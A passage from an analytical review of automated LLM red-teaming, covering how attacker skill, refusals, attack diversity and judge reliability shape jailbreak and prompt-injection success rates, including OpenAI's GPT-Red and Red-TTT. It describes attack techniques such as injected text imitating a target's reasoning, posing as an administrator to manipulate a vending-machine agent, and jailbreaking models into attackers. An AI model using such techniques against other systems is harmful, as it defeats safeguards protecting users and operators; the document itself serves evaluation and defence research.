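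MMLU-Pro works less well for targets. In the separate fits, the success rate of an evenly matched attacker ranges from 18% to 95% across targets, even without the four early Llama models. If only the difference in scores mattered, *b* would be about the same for every target. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B have almost the same MMLU-Pro score, but the fitted success rate for an equal attacker is 54% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama. Safety training must account for much of this. Panfilov and colleagues note that the Llama 2 models were known for refusing too much, and that Llama-3-8B seems to have been trained on attacks.

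The steep fall for the most capable targets is uncertain too. The closed models were tested only with PAIR and, for the strongest attackers, TAP. Crescendo and PAP did worse overall but better on the more robust targets, so including them might have raised the attack success rates against the closed models. The curves also fit recent closed models poorly, with an R² of 0.29 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

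Panfilov and colleagues used the curves to forecast how well human attackers will do as models improve. They assumed a person with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, without testing any people, and used a median curve with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. But the separate fits in their appendix, leaving out the same four Llama models, have medians of about *k* = 1.45 and *b* = 1.23, which give a very different forecast.

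| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Human success, published curve | Human success, medians from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 9% |

Both versions predict that human attackers will do worse against more capable models, but not how soon. The assumption about people is also doubtful. Hardly anyone would score 90% in law, chemistry and psychology, and someone can be a talented jailbreaker without doing so. People can also reuse a trick from one goal on another, which Panfilov and colleagues say their simulated attackers couldn't do.

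They also acknowledge the limitation that training a model specifically as an attacker could make it much more dangerous without raising its MMLU-Pro score.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI had complained that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work. In July 2026, it announced a model trained for automated red-teaming. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the model and used it to make GPT-5.6, then its newest model, more resistant to prompt injection.

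GPT-Red's threat model lets it change either one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a small set of ordinary files. GPT-Red can't edit privileged files, such as one holding a user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text its attack will replace or alter. It can also test drafts on the target with a limited number of queries, though the threat model doesn't specify the limit. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the target did, often with the token probabilities. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.

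Wallace and colleagues intend this to represent a realistic attacker. The editing limits are realistic, but someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox would rarely see the assistant's full record, let alone its probabilities. The attacker could get some of that information by practising with the same assistant on their own account.

The training method is self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which attacker and targets improve together. Each round goes roughly like this:

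1. The program picks a task, a target model, a place for the attack and a malicious goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes drafts, tests them on the target and submits a final version.
3. The target meets the final attack in the course of its task.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and works. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.
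5. The program adjusts the weights of both models.

When the targets learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeded less often until it found another. Early in training it wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitated the target's reasoning, and the target followed this text as if it were its own.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

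In preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often suffered mode collapse, meaning it produced a few kinds of output over and over. One attack that reliably beats the only target earns as much reward as a varied collection, so the reward doesn't encourage variety. Training against many targets with different weaknesses reduced the problem. In one run with nine targets, attacks written for one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was searching for weaknesses particular to each target. When the researchers trained the attacker against a fixed target, it became good at beating that target but worse against others.

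### How much did the training add?

Some of GPT-Red's strength comes from being able to test drafts, which also helps models without special training. Before the main training, Wallace and colleagues had an untrained attacker, a helpful-only model, use the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, where it could learn from each result. Sequential queries succeeded more often, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

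The main comparison used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did best. According to OpenAI figures reported in InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

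The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence of what training adds, because both models could test drafts. GPT-Red succeeded more often at the same number of queries, and it tended to use more queries overall. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because the human figure seems to be an average over individual attacks. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human attackers, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider.

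In a smaller experiment, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding assistant in ten scenarios, carrying lessons from one to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed on harder ones. Testing only easy scenarios would have made the two attackers look equally good.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the machine and a simulation to practise on. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by posing as a trusted administrator. It also got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

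### Less than 4% against GPT-5.6

GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when Wallace and colleagues ran it against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a low rate from an ordinary attacker, since GPT-Red had found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition.

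The 4% appears to be an average over attempts, not the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke at least once, so a persistent attacker might succeed in far more than 4% of the scenarios.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A model that has seen thousands of attacks from one source will probably resist that source better than it resists another attacker of equal skill. Wallace and colleagues tried to check for this by keeping some material out of the training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and all of agentic coding. On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The researchers deliberately held out difficult cases, and some of the failures come from grading errors, so the results don't contradict the 4%, but they show how much that figure depends on which attacks the tester chooses.

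The same problem affects the results for direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions. OpenAI reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, compared with GPT-5.5 according to The Hacker News (2026). But five of the paper's six direct-injection benchmarks consist of attacks from OpenAI's own automated attackers.

Wallace and colleagues note that the test left out protections that surround the model in a finished product, so real attackers should succeed less often. But they also note that GPT-Red had less training in image attacks, long conversations and jailbreaks, and that a low success rate on prompt injection doesn't show that GPT-5.6 resists those.

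Few outsiders can currently use an attacker like this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house. This limits misuse but also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

### Training during the attack

GPT-Red's weights stay fixed once its training ends. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) instead updates the attacker's weights while it attacks. The attacker is Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download. It makes eight attempts at a goal, then a program scores the target's answers and adjusts a small set of added weights before the next eight. This repeats for fifteen rounds, or 120 attempts per goal. The added weights are reset to zero before the next goal, so nothing carries over.

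Since one success is enough, the method favours the best attempts and doesn't try to improve the average. If attempt *i* has score *r*ᵢ, its weight is

*w*ᵢ = e^(*β* × *r*ᵢ) / (the sum of e^(*β* × *r*ⱼ) over all the attempts *j*).

The update makes attempts with above-average weight more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts scores 2 and the rest score 1. In the first round, *β* is 1/3 and the best attempt gets a weight of 0.17, slightly above the average of 0.125. In the last round, *β* is 5 and the same attempt gets 0.95. The attacker therefore explores at first and later concentrates on what has worked best. The program also reuses the best attempts from earlier rounds so the attacker doesn't lose them.

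Hu and colleagues tested three versions of the attacker on four targets, using HarmBench's standard goals. With 120 attempts per goal, the average success rate was 55.9% when the attacker's weights stayed fixed and 72.4% when they changed. The improvement ranged from 9 to 23 percentage points across the 12 combinations of attacker and target. In one combination, the fixed attacker would have needed about 17 times as many attempts to do as well, though the researchers don't claim this holds elsewhere.

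With the same budget, PAIR and TAP averaged about 14% and 15%, much worse than independent attempts. This is the opposite of what Wallace and colleagues found for sequential queries. One explanation is that learning from a record of failures takes skill, which OpenAI's attacker had and a 7-billion-parameter model largely lacks. Other differences may have contributed. Hu and colleagues didn't remove the attacker's safety training, and they scored only the final prompt each method chose, which penalizes a method with a poor internal judge. In any case, "we tested with PAIR" identifies the procedure but not the model that carried it out, and the result depends heavily on that model.

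The 72.4% calls for some caution because the classifier that decided whether an attack had succeeded also supplied part of the score that the attacker trained on. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also points out that a judge's false alarms accumulate even over independent attempts. An attacker that trains on the judge's scores can, in addition, learn to trigger false alarms.

Hu and colleagues therefore had a Gemini model rescore the results for the simplest version of the attacker, using the same instructions as the original classifier. The attacker's average success rate across the four targets rose from 38% to 57% under the original classifier and from 25% to 35% under Gemini. The gain under Gemini was still positive for every target, but the average gain was about half as large, although Hu and colleagues write that the effect doesn't shrink under independent judging.

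The budget of 120 also leaves out the queries that ask the target to grade each answer for part of the score. These could double the number of messages a provider sees. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Llama-3-8B, the simplest attacker succeeded 49% of the time with fixed weights and 66% with updates. Changing any one of several settings lowered the 66% to between 46% and 56%, so someone without the right settings might gain very little.

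### Reading a low success rate from a weak attacker

The results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, show how much an attacker's skill can change the success rate when access and the stated budget stay the same. All four attackers in this table are versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 120 attempts per goal. Other researchers had already trained one of them, Jailbreak-R1, to attack.

| Attacker | Fixed weights | Weights updated during the attack |
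|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 47.0% | 70.0% |

Under the original classifier, the plain attacker with fixed weights fell short by at least 42.5 points. Gemini rescored only the plain attacker, giving success rates of 3.5% with fixed weights and 7.5% with updated weights. The true rates may therefore be far lower than the original classifier's, but updating the weights still doubled the success rate.

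These versions share the same size and origin, so a general benchmark would probably not separate them much. An MMLU-Pro score alone therefore can't describe the attacker's skill in a threat model. A better threat model would name the attacker model, describe its training and instructions, and report how it performs against a target with known weaknesses. Even this wouldn't fully describe skill, which varies by type of attack. GPT-Red is strong at prompt injection, but its developers say it has had less practice at jailbreaks.

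A low success rate is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the same attacker would have succeeded more often against a less robust target. For example, a weak attacker might succeed on 1% of goals against a robust chatbot and 3% against a fragile one, because it lacks the skill to exploit most of the fragile one's flaws. A test of 50 goals would then produce no successes 61% of the time on the robust chatbot and 22% of the time on the fragile one, so seeing no successes would be only weak evidence of robustness. If a skilled attacker would succeed on 60% of goals against the fragile chatbot, a test by that attacker with no successes would practically rule out fragility.

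A weak attacker's failure is still useful evidence about real attackers who are no more skilled and use similar methods. But real attackers can improve quickly by downloading a better model, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

Keeping the same attacker for years also makes progress look better than it is. On the published forecast curve, an attacker with a score of 0.62 succeeds 31% of the time against a target with the same score, and 5% of the time against a later target that scores 0.85. A developer could report this as a sixfold improvement in safety. But if real attackers had also moved to a model that scores 0.85, their predicted success rate would still be 31%.

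## Do safety-trained attacker models search less than a real attacker would?

A model that can write jailbreaks is still a weak attacker if it refuses to write them. Most capable models have had refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests, and many of them treat writing a jailbreak as a harmful request. Real attackers don't have this reluctance. Several studies have recorded attack attempts lost to refusals. It is much less clear whether a safety-trained model that agrees to attack also searches less widely, because researchers have rarely compared the same model with and without refusal training.

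Suppose the goal is again to make a chatbot explain how magicians saw someone in half, and the attacker model has a hundred attempts. It might refuse the task and send nothing. It might hold back, asking only about the history of stage magic and getting friendly answers that don't reveal the method. Or it might ask for the method every time, always with the same story about a retiring magician. An attacker that only lacked skill would ask for the method in many different ways, all of them unconvincing. The measured success rate is 0% in each case, but the logs differ.

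| Problem | What the logs show | How to tell it from lack of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The attacker's output is a refusal or is unreadable, and few messages reach the target | Give the model a harmless goal in the same format. An unskilled model does badly at that too |
| Weakened attempts | The target answers most messages, and the judge marks the answers harmless | Send the same messages to a helpful-only model. If its answers are harmless too, the messages probably didn't ask for anything harmful |
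| Repetition | The target refuses real requests that fall into a few groups | Give the attacker a tactic it hasn't tried. If it then succeeds, it could already carry the tactic out |

Testers who want to measure skill alone have to remove these problems first. Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals, so the attackers' success rates don't measure how well the same models would have done as released.

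### Models that decline to attack

Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, tested commercial models as attackers. These models normally refuse such work, so the researchers first jailbroke them. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then achieved 93% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 91%, compared with 98% for human red-teamers. (The paper's introduction swaps the two models' figures, but the abstract and the company's summary give this order.) A tester who used either model as released and counted its refusals as failed attacks would have badly underestimated what it could do.

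Willingness to attack varied even between two versions of one model. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused extremely often, and when it agreed, it often went back to refusing a few messages later. The October 2024 version, sold under the same name, cooperated and became one of the two best attackers. A threat model that names the attacker only as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" therefore leaves unclear whether the attacker would usually refuse or cooperate.

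For the second version of the paper, Kritz and colleagues tried twelve more models, and ten of them agreed and wrote attacks. The exceptions were the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed that it thought the user wanted it to carry out the harmful request itself, so it refused. The log of such a run would contain a refusal, even though the model never considered the task it had been given. OpenAI's o3 had second thoughts, but mostly after it had finished an attack and seen the target's reply, so it still worked as an attacker.

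It can be hard to tell whether a model is unwilling to attack or unable to, as with GPT-4o. Scale AI's summary of its work, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, says GPT-4o "was not able to red-team", but the first version of the paper lists it among the models the researchers had turned into attackers. Both would be true if GPT-4o agreed to attack but did it badly.

Later models did better once they complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved 97.5% of the goals against GPT-4o. Against the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harder target, the best attacker was o3 with 60.5%. Kritz and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what these models can do, because they prepared every model the same way and didn't tailor the preparation to each one.

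Earlier studies mostly used open models or private uncensored ones as attackers because the strongest models refused. PAIR, for example, used Mixtral, and TAP used Vicuna-13B. Using such models avoids most refusals, but they may be less skilled than the best models available to a real attacker.

Refusals are still common in 2026. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small study of long adversarial conversations, reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary trials, so the researcher trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write them. A shorter version of the paper, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, gives the same 85% for "off-the-shelf LLMs" in general. That claim is too broad, because the longer version reports the figure only for GPT-4, which was already an old model.

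*ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attacker that plans over long conversations, reports that most of the instruction-tuned models its researchers tried refused to attack, leaving them with only the Qwen-3 family. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.5-9B, often refused to write attacks and refused 91.8% of a set of harmful requests.

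Other safety-trained models attack when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 was an effective attacker in tests by Jain, Hartmann and Li. The goal may explain much of the difference. One of their scenarios was getting a weak paper accepted at a conference, which is far less dangerous than the goals involving explosives and nerve agents that Burzyński and colleagues used. A model that attacks in one test may therefore refuse in another, so testers should count refusals separately for each kind of goal.

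### What a refusal does to the success rate

Suppose a test has 100 goals. The attacker refuses 40 of them and succeeds on 30 of the other 60. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the reported success rate is 30%. The success rate on the goals the attacker attempted is 50%.

The 50% may also be wrong, because the refused goals may differ from the rest. The true rate for the full list is 30% if a willing attacker would have failed on all 40 refused goals, and 70% if it would have succeeded on all of them. Attacker models probably refuse the most harmful goals most often, and the target may also resist those goals best, which would put the true rate below 50%. But this test can't confirm that, so an accurate report would give the range from 30% to 70%, along with the number of refusals.

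Automated tools handle an attacker model's refusals in different ways. The program in *ATTCK-R* requires the attacker's plan and next message in a fixed format, so a plain refusal stops the run. Owiredu-Ashley's program records the refusal, sends nothing to the target, and goes on to the next round, but the lost round still counts towards the limit of ten. Two refusals in a row end the conversation. For the same attacker behaviour in the example above, a tester would report 50% if they discarded broken runs but 30% if they counted lost rounds as failures.

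An attacker's refusals can also distort a comparison between targets. Owiredu-Ashley ran five conversations with each of three targets, and the specially trained attacker still refused three times, always when attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's wording when it declined a request may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. The attacker succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini and two of five with Claude Opus 4.6, but Owiredu-Ashley warns that Gemini's figure partly reflects the attacker's failures.

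That warning is right in principle, but the effect here was probably small. The attacker lost three of the 41 turns across the five Gemini conversations, or about 7%. The paper describes the loss as three of ten possible turns, but ten was the limit for each conversation. With only five conversations per target, the difference between one success and two could also easily be chance.

### Attempts that ask for too little

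Besides refusing, Llama-3.3-70B also failed as the attacker in *ATTCK-R* by filling in every part of the required format without writing an attack. This produced a long exchange with the target but no serious jailbreak attempt. Such a failure is harder to spot than a refusal. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot assist" would miss it, and the test would record that the target had withstood a long attack.

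*ATTCK-R* doesn't report how often this behaviour occurs. Measuring that would take some work, because somebody would have to read each message and decide whether a full answer would achieve the goal.

Weak attempts may also have causes other than safety training. In trial runs of up to 30 rounds, Owiredu-Ashley's trained attacker gradually stopped pursuing its goal and began to copy the target's friendly tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and attributes it to the training examples, which were all single messages and so never taught the model to pursue a goal through a long conversation. Shortening the conversations to ten rounds and instructing the attacker not to copy the target's tone reduced the problem.

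An attacker model can also stop too early because it mistakes a failed attempt for a success. In early trials by Kritz and colleagues, the attackers judged their own attempts and often counted answers that looked alarming but contained nothing harmful, such as made-up instructions in a story. The researchers therefore used a separate judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

Training can discourage half-hearted attempts directly. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues scored each attempt by how close the target's answer came to the most harmful answer possible, so a harmless chat received a low score. They also rejected attempts that already contained the forbidden content and only asked for a change such as a translation, since the user would learn nothing new. Another filter rejected attempts that didn't look like plausible user conversations, which presumably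 rules out the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces. An attacker's search can therefore be narrow partly because the people who trained it chose to restrict it.

### How varied are the attacks?

Researchers measure the variety of attacks in several ways, and the measures can disagree. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines two measures. One counts the short word sequences that the prompts share. The other compares the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The combined score is higher when the prompts are less alike. The table averages the paper's results over eight targets.

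| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 42% | 0.75 |
| TAP | 46% | 0.78 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects strategies as it goes | 52% | 0.92 |
| Jailbreak-R1 without example attacks | 56% | 0.86 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 65% | 0.98 |

Jailbreak-R1 has an advantage on this measure because its training rewarded low similarity, calculated in the same two ways. AutoDAN-Turbo had no such training and still scored well above PAIR and TAP. The score also doesn't show how many tactics an attacker uses. A hundred role-play prompts with different characters and settings could be worded quite differently but all rely on the same trick.

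In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a program that builds each instruction to the attacker model from a collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. They count how many different requests and tactics appear among the successful attacks, and measure the average similarity of the attacks' embeddings.

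They compared three ways of choosing what to combine. One chose at random. The other two learned from earlier results, with a "subtle" setting that explored widely and an "aggressive" one that concentrated on whatever had worked. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B.

| Choice of instructions | Successes | Different requests | Different tactics | Average similarity |
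|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.26 |
| Subtle | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.27 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.35 |

The aggressive setting had nearly three times as many successes as the subtle one but covered fewer different requests. A developer who wants to know how many kinds of harmful requests get through would learn more from the subtle setting, despite its much lower success rate.

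These counts depend on how finely one divides the tactics. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the subtle setting's successful tactics by meaning, they found nine families, such as fictional framing and role-play. So the same run used either 1,414 tactics or nine. The smaller number is more useful to a tester deciding how much a series of failures proves.

### A thousand attempts that count as ten

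Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at a goal, but they fall into five tactics with 200 attempts each. If one attempt with a tactic fails, the next attempt with the same tactic will probably fail too, so it adds less information than a fresh idea would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They use the formula

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

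where *N* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of attempts per tactic, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two attempts that use the same tactic. If *ρ* is 0, the tactic makes no difference and all 1,000 attempts count in full. If *ρ* is 1, every attempt with a tactic gives the same result, and the test has really made only five attempts.

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about ten. Making 10,000 attempts with the same five tactics would still give about ten, because each tactic counts for at most 1/*ρ*, or two, effective attempts. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 100 tactics, with ten attempts each, would give about 182.

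This changes what a test with no successes can show. After a thousand independent failures, the 95% upper limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds is about 0.3%, but after ten it is about 26%. The formula is only a rough guide when every attempt fails, because it describes how precisely a test measures an average. If the tactics' chances of success follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit is about 10%, which is still more than thirty times the limit for a thousand independent attempts.

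Even the 10% applies only to the kinds of tactics this attacker model tends to choose. It doesn't cover a real attacker who thinks of a sixth tactic that the model would never have written.

The example assumes a correlation of 0.5. A tester can estimate the real value from a run with some successes by checking whether the successes cluster in a few tactics. If nothing succeeds, the data contain no information about the correlation, and the tester has to use a value from another target.

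### What makes the search narrow?

Safety training could narrow an attacker model's search by steering it away from the tactics that most resemble what it has learned to refuse. Training or selecting the model for success could also narrow the search, as GPT-Red's mode collapse in early experiments suggests. Instructions that mention only a few approaches could have the same effect if the model sticks to them.

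The pursuit of success is the best-supported explanation. Zymet and colleagues used the same attacker model, Mixtral, in all three of their comparisons. Their aggressive and subtle settings differed only in the rule for choosing instructions, so Mixtral's safety training can't explain why the aggressive setting covered fewer requests. That setting narrowed the range of requests much more than the range of tactics. The researchers suggest this happened because the targets were guarded against particular kinds of request but not against particular tactics. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect where the targets were weak.

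Burzyński and colleagues saw more extreme narrowing. They trained attackers by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When they removed the penalty, the attackers in two of three runs ended up writing almost the same thing every time. Their scores were still about as high as with a moderate penalty, so a tester with a single goal would not have noticed the narrowing from the results.

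Attackers that Burzyński and colleagues trained separately also arrived at similar strategies, often addressing the target as an expert or a teacher. The scoring rules probably contributed, because a prompt scored nothing if it asked for fiction or named a research paper. Training therefore didn't reward some of the most common jailbreak tactics.

An attacker model's instructions also affect how widely it searches. Guo and colleagues blame the limited variety of PAIR and TAP on their predefined strategies. In the second version of their study, Kritz and colleagues first let each attacker plan its own attacks, then gave it eight strategies written by experienced human red-teamers, one at a time. The attackers achieved some goals only with the human strategies, which suggests that they could carry out tactics they hadn't thought of. However, each strategy also came with up to ten more rounds,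 so some of those successes may be due to the extra attempts.

A wide choice of strategies isn't enough, though. In their first version, the same researchers found that an attacker did worse when it could choose from the whole list than when it had to work through the strategies one at a time.

Guo and colleagues trained two versions of Jailbreak-R1 from the same safety-trained Qwen model, one of which was first trained on 2,000 example attacks. That version had a higher success rate and produced more varied attacks. The researchers conclude that without prior knowledge, reinforcement learning settles on a few attacks that work. That is plausible, but training a model on 2,000 jailbreaks may also make it less likely to refuse, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prior knowledge from the effect of fewer refusals.

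None of these studies directly shows that safety training narrows an attacker's search. A tester might find signs of it by checking which tactics are missing. An attacker held back by safety training should avoid the most harmful-looking tactics even when they would work, whereas one trained for success should repeat whatever works.

### Safety-trained judges

Safety training can also affect the judge. Owiredu-Ashley argues that a safety-trained judge faces a conflict when it reads something like malware instructions. It might refuse to grade the answer or score it too low. Either would make the target look safer than it is.

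Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 grade every answer from 1, a firm refusal, to 5, full compliance. They report that pairs of judges gave the same score between 41% and 60% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because about 85% of all the scores were 1 or 2, and two judges who picked scores at random in the same proportions would agree about 38% of the time. The least consistent pair, Claude and Gemini, agreed only slightly more often than that.

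Most of the disagreement was about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which had little effect on the success rate. All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks. The models also scored their own answers slightly higher than other models' answers, 1.87 on average against 1.76, but the sample is too small to show a real difference. More importantly, all three judges were safety-trained and no person checked their scores. If they all graded harmful answers too gently, they would still agree with one another, and the error wouldn't show up in the results.

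Crescendo's automated judge is more direct evidence, because it sometimes marked successful attacks as failures for breaking safety rules. But safety training doesn't always explain a judge's low scores. When Burzyński and colleagues had five other models rescore 1,024 answers, the strictest was a DeepSeek model. When it rejected an answer, the reason was nearly always that it judged the chemistry not to be real, and it may have been right. Only a comparison with expert human graders can show which low scores are mistakes. Until that is done, testers can at least record a judge's refusals as missing results rather than failed attacks.

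### The same model with and without refusals

The cleanest way to measure the effect of refusal training would be to compare two versions of one attacker that differ only in that training. The closest published test is a small experiment by Burzyński and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B to get gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give instructions for making an explosive. Three training runs started from the ordinary Qwen model and three from a version whose refusals had already been removed. All six runs had the same number of training steps and attempts per step.

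| Starting model | Refusals after training | Success rate in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% to 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Refusals removed | 0% | 7.8%, 0%, 0% |

This is very weak evidence that refusals made a difference. Only one of the six runs succeeded, and if refusals had no effect, that run had a 50% chance of being in the non-refusing group. The experiment also compares an attacker that almost always refuses with one that never does, so it can't show whether a model that agrees to attack searches less widely because of its safety training.

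The rest of the study suggests that the training method can matter more than the initial refusals. Attackers that started from the ordinary, refusing model succeeded on the same goal 61% of the time on average when the target was made harder to attack in small steps. Attackers that started from the version without refusals but trained directly against the original target never achieved that goal.

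Refusals can also disappear during training. The six runs in the table used a reward method called PRBO. In 40 of 48 single-goal PRBO runs, the attacker never stopped refusing and never succeeded. When the researchers used PRBO to train on eight goals at once, every attacker stopped refusing and succeeded at least half the time. A developer who can train an attacker may therefore lose little by starting from a safety-trained model, while a tester who only gives instructions to a commercial model could lose most attempts to refusals.

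A proper test would start with two copies of one helpful-only model. One would get refusal training and the other the same amount of training on harmless material, because any further training might affect how varied a model's writing is. Both would then attack the same targets with the same instructions and number of attempts, and a refusal would count as an attempt. Some goals would be harmless, such as the magician's secret, to check that the two copies were equally skilled.

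The tester would record how often each copy refused, how many of its messages actually asked for the forbidden thing, how many tactics it used, and how its success rate grew with the number of attempts. If the copies did equally well on harmless goals but the refusing copy did worse on harmful ones, the refusal training would be the likely cause. Giving both copies the same list of tactics would then show whether the refusing copy hadn't thought of them or was unwilling to use them. The tester could repeat the comparison after training both copies with rewards for success, to separate the effect of rewards.

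If the true success rates were 30% and 50%, such a test would need only about 90 harmful goals for each copy to detect the difference four times out of five.

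## How do simulated attackers differ from real ones?

An attacker model that never refuses may still attack quite differently from a person. Researchers have compared the two in paid studies and public contests, but the human participants are only stand-ins for criminals.

### Human testers and automated attacks

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced human testers 240 HarmBench goals and a chat window. Most had worked on at least three leading models before those models were released. Each had up to 30 minutes per goal and could send any number of messages. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The targets were versions of Llama-3-8B with four different defences.

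| Defence | Human testers | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR (the Circuit Breakers method) | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0%, as its developers reported |

The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. They warned against comparing the human and automated results directly because the threat models differed. Human attackers could talk to the target over many turns and choose among three temperature settings, while every automated attack had to succeed in a single turn. But two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the human attackers couldn't see. The human attackers also had limited time, whereas the automated attacks had a set number of steps.

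About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, so much of the gap may come from letting testers take several turns. It's hard to tell how much, because testers who are allowed many turns have no reason to try to succeed in one.

Developers have since made automated attacks conversational. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, presented at ICML 2025, instructs a language model to hold an adversarial conversation as a human tester would. *HarmNet* (2025) reports 98.4% success for its multi-turn attack on Llama-3-8B, but the model had none of the four defences, so the result doesn't show that the attack would match the human testers. The trained attacker that Nasr and colleagues used is better evidence that automated attacks can do so, because it broke Circuit Breakers every time. In the study by Kritz and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also came within five points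 of human red-teamers against GPT-4o.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a website where users try to get past protected language models by hand or with a program. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But users chose whether to automate, and someone who writes a program for a challenge is probably more skilled and more committed than someone who types a few messages. The researchers also labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so many people who soon gave up lowered the manual success rate.

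The gap in the 2024 study therefore seems to reflect the one-message limit on automated attacks at that time more than a lasting human advantage. That limit still matters when comparing targets. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models with both single messages and conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently.

### Three contests

Contests provide much larger records of people attacking language models. Gandalf is an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot. A player proves success by entering the password, so the game doesn't need a fallible judge. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a version in late 2024 that randomly assigned players to different models and defences.

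Gray Swan, another security company, pays people who find successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its spring 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute, in which people used chat and prompt injection to attack AI agents that had simulated tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a late 2025 contest in which an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

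| | Gandalf | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 15,448 players | Almost 2,000 people | 464 people |
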